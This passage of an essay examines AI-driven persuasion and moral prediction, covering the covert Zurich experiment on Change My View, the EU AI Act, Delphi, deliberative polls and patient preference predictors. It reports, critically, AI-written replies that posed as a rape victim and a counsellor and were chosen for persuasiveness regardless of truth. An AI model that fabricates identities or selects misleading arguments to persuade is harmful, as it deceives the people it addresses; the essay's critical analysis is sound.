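The program would send C here, and would send A only if A scored highest. None of the three accounts fully explains why this is worrying. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others even with good arguments, if they choose them for some reason other than their being good. Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, similarly argues that a manipulator's fault is not caring whether the influence reveals reasons to the other person.

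By this standard, sending A can be manipulative too. The standard may be too strict, since many honest fundraisers choose whichever true story raises the most money. But it suggests a practical test: would the program still have sent A if a misleading draft had scored higher? A charity could pass by rejecting false and seriously incomplete drafts before scoring the rest. In this example, that would lower predicted agreement by 0.8 points.

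### The secret experiment on Change My View

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried a similar method on Change My View, a forum where posters award a delta to replies that change their view. According to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, and another model chose the best one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. Nobody told the posters that they were debating AI or taking part in an experiment.

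The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies, based only on the post, earned a delta 17% of the time. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history, and earned one 18% of the time. Replies from a model fine-tuned on successful past comments earned one 9% of the time. The small gain from personalisation and the poor result from fine-tuning are both consistent with the larger 2025 experiments.

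The human success rate was 3%, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human repliers. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out posts that were later deleted. They never posted an unselected draft, so the results don't show how much the tournament helped.

Some of the replies included invented life stories. The forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the model's instructions for guessing posters' characteristics also included the false statement that users had given informed consent.

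The researchers argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that the study wouldn't have been feasible with disclosure, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful. When the moderators complained, the university replied that the risks were minimal and the insights important enough to justify publication.

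The moderators replied that posters had agreed to debate people, not to serve as research subjects. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum could not serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots.

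On the bypassing account, the replies were mostly not manipulative, because posters read and weighed the arguments. On the other accounts, at least the replies with invented life stories were manipulative. A survivor's testimony is evidence about what abuse is like, and these posters received fabricated evidence, which makes the replies cases of type C. Checking comments for harmful content does not prevent this. Replies without a false biography are less clear, but on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, posting through an ordinary user account implies that a person is writing.

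Manipulation and lack of consent are also separate problems. Even if every reply had been true and labelled as AI, the researchers would still have experimented on people who hadn't agreed to it. The claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is plausible for this design, but Velez and colleagues later studied covert persuasion with volunteers who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Those volunteers may have been more on guard, which is a real scientific drawback, but a modest one compared with deceiving hundreds of strangers.

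The principal investigator received a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, and the university promised stricter reviews.

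### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only when it meets strict conditions. Under Article 5, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

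Draft C is deceptive, but Article 5 may not cover it, because losing a few dollars to a real charity is probably not significant harm. Laws against fraud or misleading advertising might cover it. Draft B is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define "manipulative", and its preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative. Article 5 also concerns decisions and behaviour, so a chatbot that changed someone's moral view of euthanasia without affecting what they did would probably fall outside it.

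Article 50, which the Act scheduled to apply from August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It doesn't require anyone to reveal that a program chose the reply for its persuasive effect. Systems intended to influence how people vote generally count as high-risk, which brings extra duties but not a ban. Most of the Zurich experiment took place before the Act's bans applied. It is unclear whether the Act would have stopped the experiment, because it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

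## Whether a predicted judgement has moral authority

Suppose a model predicts that most people would call an act wrong, and it is right about them. Someone deciding whether to do it might take the prediction as a reason not to, on these grounds:

1. The model accurately predicts what people judge to be right or wrong.
2. People's considered judgements are evidence of what is right or wrong.
3. So the model's output is evidence of what is right or wrong.

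The argument has a gap because people make many judgements without careful thought. Closing it would require the model to predict what people think after reflection.

Even then, the output would usually be no better than the judgements behind it. Suppose the majority is right about 80% of wrong acts and 80% of acceptable ones. A model that matches the majority 90% of the time, with its mismatches falling at random, is morally right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases:

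| How often the majority is right | Model that matches the majority 90% of the time | Model that always matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 30% |

In the last row, better predictions make the model a worse moral guide. A model could also be a better guide than the majority, if most of its disagreements with the majority were cases where the majority is mistaken. But we couldn't tell this from its accuracy score.

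### Quick verdicts and considered ones

Most of the data behind these models are quick verdicts on short texts. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, point out how much such texts leave out. They cite an experiment in which people made different choices when they acted out moral dilemmas in virtual reality than when they read about them. Some of Delphi's answers aren't about morality. For example, its verdict that drinking soy milk is bad if you have a soy allergy is health advice.

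How long people wait before answering can also change their verdict. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a finding that people stick more closely to a rule's wording after a forced delay. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, someone answering at once might excuse an ambulance, while someone who has to wait might say that it broke the rule. The delay may let people suppress an immediate moral response, so slower answers aren't necessarily wiser.

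Slow judgements are also expensive to collect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then using both to predict the rest of the slow ones. Their questions were factual, not moral. People judged whether a politician's statement was true, or made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. For the estimates, they gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and then three more. These are the mean squared errors in predicting the slow answers:

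| | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, with all slow answers in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

For the estimates, 3% of the slow answers were enough to get about two-thirds of the improvement over always predicting 50%. However, people's slow answers differed less from their quick ones than Evans and colleagues had hoped, which made the task easier, and they concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. The method that did best with all the data used other people's answers to a question rather than its wording, so it could not have predicted answers to a new question.

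More recent research uses deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, then answers again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think with a better opportunity to consider the question. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a South Korean poll from 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They had six language models play 498 people from the poll's first survey, read summaries of both sides, and discuss the issue in groups of six. This table shows the percentage who favoured resuming, among those who took a side:

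| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel backed resuming it. The results were similar when the simulated people couldn't see each other's contributions, so a large part of the change in opinion didn't come from discussion. A better simulation may be possible, since Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave them only a few facts about each person. But the evidence that models can predict considered judgements is weak, and neither study covered judgements about whether particular acts are right or wrong.

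### Working from both ends

Rawls's 1951 procedure already allowed people to use principles to correct some of their considered judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set out the method of reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, people revise whichever seems less credible, and they continue until their principles and judgements fit together.

Singer's argument about the drowning child can start this process. Many people might accept these three claims:

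- It is fine to spend $4,000 on a holiday.
- It would be wrong to let a child drown to avoid losing $4,000.
- A child's death matters just as much if it happens far away.

These three claims are hard to reconcile if giving $4,000 to a charity would prevent a child's death. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium might give up the holiday, decide that distance matters after all, or look for another difference between the cases, such as the number of other people who could help. An accurate predictor would only show that most people accept all three claims.

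Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on conflicting judgements can't provide a coherent moral standard. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophy routinely starts from inconsistent intuitions and that only the finished principles have to be consistent. They are right about the starting point, but reaching consistent principles still requires some way to resolve the conflicts. In their 2025 article, they acknowledge that Delphi does not complete the whole process.

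Singer objected in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974) that reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to judgements that may come from discarded religious beliefs or from customs that no longer serve a purpose. Prejudices can also be consistent with one another. Defenders answer that people should also test their principles against scientific findings and rival moral theories, which gives them more chances to discover a prejudice but doesn't guarantee that they will.

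### When the majority is wrong

Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe. A model trained on typical opinions there could learn that prejudice. Many people in earlier centuries accepted slavery, and a perfect predictor of their judgements would have labelled slavery acceptable.

Whether a crowd can correct its members' mistakes depends on how those mistakes arise. Talat and colleagues mention a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the truth, but deny that moral questions are like this. Jiang and colleagues note that moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, could still expect the average of many moral judgements to approach the truth.

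Even if moral realism is correct, the majority's judgement is reliable only under certain conditions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person's chance is only 40%. People who learned the same prejudice from the same culture don't make independent errors, so polling more of them won't help much. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that shared prejudice is a crucial limitation of learning morality from crowdworkers.

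Moral disagreement weakens the evidence further. A forecast that 55% of people will call an act wrong and 45% will not gives little reason to side with the 55%. It also matters why people disagree. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murder, and a good study could settle whether it does. If they agree on its effects but not on whether murderers deserve to die, the number of people on each side doesn't show who is right.

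Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Some of them hold that what is right for a community depends on what its members would accept on reflection. This makes predicting people's judgements more important than if those judgements were only evidence of what is right. But the predictions would have to be about reflective judgements, which models have not been shown to predict.

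### Is Delphi a survey or a judge?

Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi answers "It's wrong" rather than reporting that most crowdworkers disapprove of an act. They regard this answer as a prescription, whatever Delphi's developers intended. They call deriving moral standards from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without giving anyone a chance to debate. Such debate matters because it can change the accepted view, as it helped to do with slavery.

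Another concern is that no one is accountable for Delphi's judgements. A crowdworker can defend a judgement or take it back, but Delphi combines many people's judgements into new ones that none of them made. More accurate predictions would not solve any of these problems, so Talat and colleagues consider such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that moving from common opinion to what people ought to do "requires additional arguments", which they do not offer. They also reject using Delphi for real decisions.

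This reply defends the research better than it defends the output. Survey results show who was asked and how many gave each answer, which an output such as "It's wrong" leaves out. A model that instead answered "About 85% of US crowdworkers would call this wrong" would avoid much of the criticism. Talat and colleagues themselves accept that a model might be useful for describing a population's views, if researchers justify it by comparing it with surveys and other established methods.

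Some uses of Delphi also treat its predicted verdicts as standards to follow. Jiang and colleagues used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions. Treating predictions this way may be harmless in a story, but it still needs a justification that predictive accuracy can't provide.

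### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting moral judgements to predicting people's answers to mathematical questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger, and so would be a poor calculator.

Snoswell and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess a model's moral reasoning, including whether its judgements are reasonable and consistent, instead of counting how often its verdicts match a reference answer. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

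Kilov and colleagues had six models and a group of people identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Then 590 people compared the responses in pairs. On 12 vignettes from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. Its largest advantage was in identifying relevant features, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. The human responses set a high standard because the researchers had picked the best of four to six for each vignette.

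The earlier vignettes left out most irrelevant details, which made the relevant ones easier to find. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But the result shows why a high score on vignettes with few irrelevant details is weak evidence that a model can give good advice, since the person asking may not know which details matter.

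This kind of test still partly has the original problem, because the raters decided which reasoning was better and a model could do well by giving reasons that people like. But reasons are more useful than bare verdicts because a reader can check them. If the reason given is that a plan would break a promise to a third person, the reader can find out whether there was a promise and decide how much it matters. That reason deserves the same weight whether it came from a model, a philosopher or a neighbour.

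### When persuasion tracks truth

A similar argument starts from persuasion:

1. An argument that persuades most people is probably sound.
2. The model accurately predicts that a certain argument will persuade most people.
3. So that argument is probably sound.

The first premise is doubtful because two arguments with contradictory conclusions can both persuade people, though at most one can be sound. ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five shifted users' judgements towards whichever side it took.

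How much persuasion reveals depends on how often unsound arguments persuade people. Suppose 20% of the arguments in circulation are sound, and 60% of the sound ones persuade most people:

| Unsound arguments that persuade most people | Persuasive arguments that are sound |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |

In the second row, a sound argument is twice as likely to persuade as an unsound one, yet two-thirds of persuasive arguments are unsound. In the third row, an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is sound. The 2026 experiments with elite debaters suggest that political conversations can be close to the third row, since inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

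Persuasion is a better guide to truth when listeners can check the premises and hear the best counterarguments. A proof that convinces mathematicians who have spent months looking for a mistake in it is probably correct. Searching thousands of drafts for the most persuasive one makes persuasion a worse guide unless the program also checks whether their claims are true, because it will find the rare false claim that is unusually persuasive.

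Deliberative polls try to improve the conditions in which people form opinions by giving them balanced materials, discussions with people who disagree, and access to competing experts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use these polls as a standard for AI influence. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots about policy proposals from four earlier polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, opinion changes after the policy conversations were positively associated with the changes in the polls. The control group showed no such association.

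On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, which may be chance). One possible reason is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do.

A match with the polls is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the new opinions are correct. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a chatbot might sometimes influence people for the better by moving them in the opposite direction from a poll. They advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same changes of opinion in a very different way.

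### Advice that changes the answer

People sometimes rate AI's moral answers above human ones. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults unlabelled pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. When later told that a computer had written one of each pair, they could usually tell which. A machine passes the original Turing test if people can't distinguish it from a person, but GPT-4 may have failed here because of the quality of its answers.

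Such ratings measure perceived quality, just as readers' ratings of an argument measure how convincing they find it. They matter because people may follow advice they admire, and users of ChatGPT underestimated how much its advice had influenced them. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's responses to an AI's moral verdict depend on whether it agrees with their own view and on their general attitude to AI.

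A predictor that gives advice can change the judgements it predicts. Suppose 60% of people would call an act wrong, a model forecasts 70%, and publishing the forecast shifts opinion 30% of the way towards it. The real figure rises to 63%, and the model's error appears to fall from 10 points to 7. If developers retrain the model on the new answers and it again forecasts 10 points too high, the figure rises to 66%. After five rounds it is 75%, although nobody has offered a new reason to think the act wrong.

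Real people may not respond so regularly, but the general effect is plausible. People who saw how a forum had voted on a dilemma were more likely to change their verdict or become less sure of it. Jiang and colleagues also cite research showing that people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people try to. Labelling the output as a survey result would be more honest but might not make it less influential. Researchers would need to keep testing such a model on people who haven't seen its forecasts to find out how accurate it is.

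### A patient who can no longer speak

A woman has had a severe stroke, can't communicate and left no instructions about her care. Her doctors could keep her alive on a ventilator, but she may never recover enough to recognise her family. Under a common medical standard called substituted judgement, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen.

Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposes a statistical model that predicts a patient's choice from the preferences of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor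 for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writing and other personal information.

The case for prediction is stronger here than it was for Delphi. The doctors already have a moral reason to respect this patient's wishes, and an accurate prediction would help them do so, whether or not strangers' opinions reveal what is right. The prediction might also relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding.

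A predictor would have to beat simple alternatives, such as always predicting the most common choice among patients in the same condition. Its training data would probably come from people imagining an illness they don't have, and they may feel differently if they become ill. Language models also predict individuals' judgements much less accurately than group averages, and their stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate when they are wrong.

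One objection would apply even to an accurate model. *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares predictions of a patient's preferences to a court case that rests on statistics alone. If 80% of the people at a concert got in without paying, that hardly seems enough to hold any one audience member liable. Similarly, if a patient cannot speak for herself, that 80% of women her age would refuse a ventilator may seem the wrong kind of reason to withhold one from her. The objection is weaker against a model that uses her own letters and past decisions. Relatives rely on generalisations too, but they can also explain that she hated hospitals or had fought to survive an earlier illness, and the doctors can question them about it.

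The probability alone doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Let *p* be the probability that she would refuse the ventilator. If wrongly letting her die is four times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive, the doctors should withhold it only if

*p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.8.

If wrongly withholding a ventilator from a patient is four times as bad as wrongly putting her on one, a well-calibrated prediction of 70% that she would have refused it still favours treatment. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the same prediction would favour withholding the ventilator. Setting this ratio is a moral judgement, and the patient's own view of the two mistakes should count heavily in it.

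She might also have wanted her family to decide, even if they were more likely than a model to choose wrongly. The doctors should not override that wish for the sake of accuracy. If they use a model, they could ask the relatives what they think she would have wanted before showing them its answer, so that it doesn't shape their memories of her.

A model that predicts a patient's judgements may be best used while she can still correct it. It could predict her answers to several medical scenarios, and she could change the wrong ones, explain her reasons and say who should decide in cases nobody foresaw. The resulting document would have authority because she had approved it, regardless of how it was drafted.
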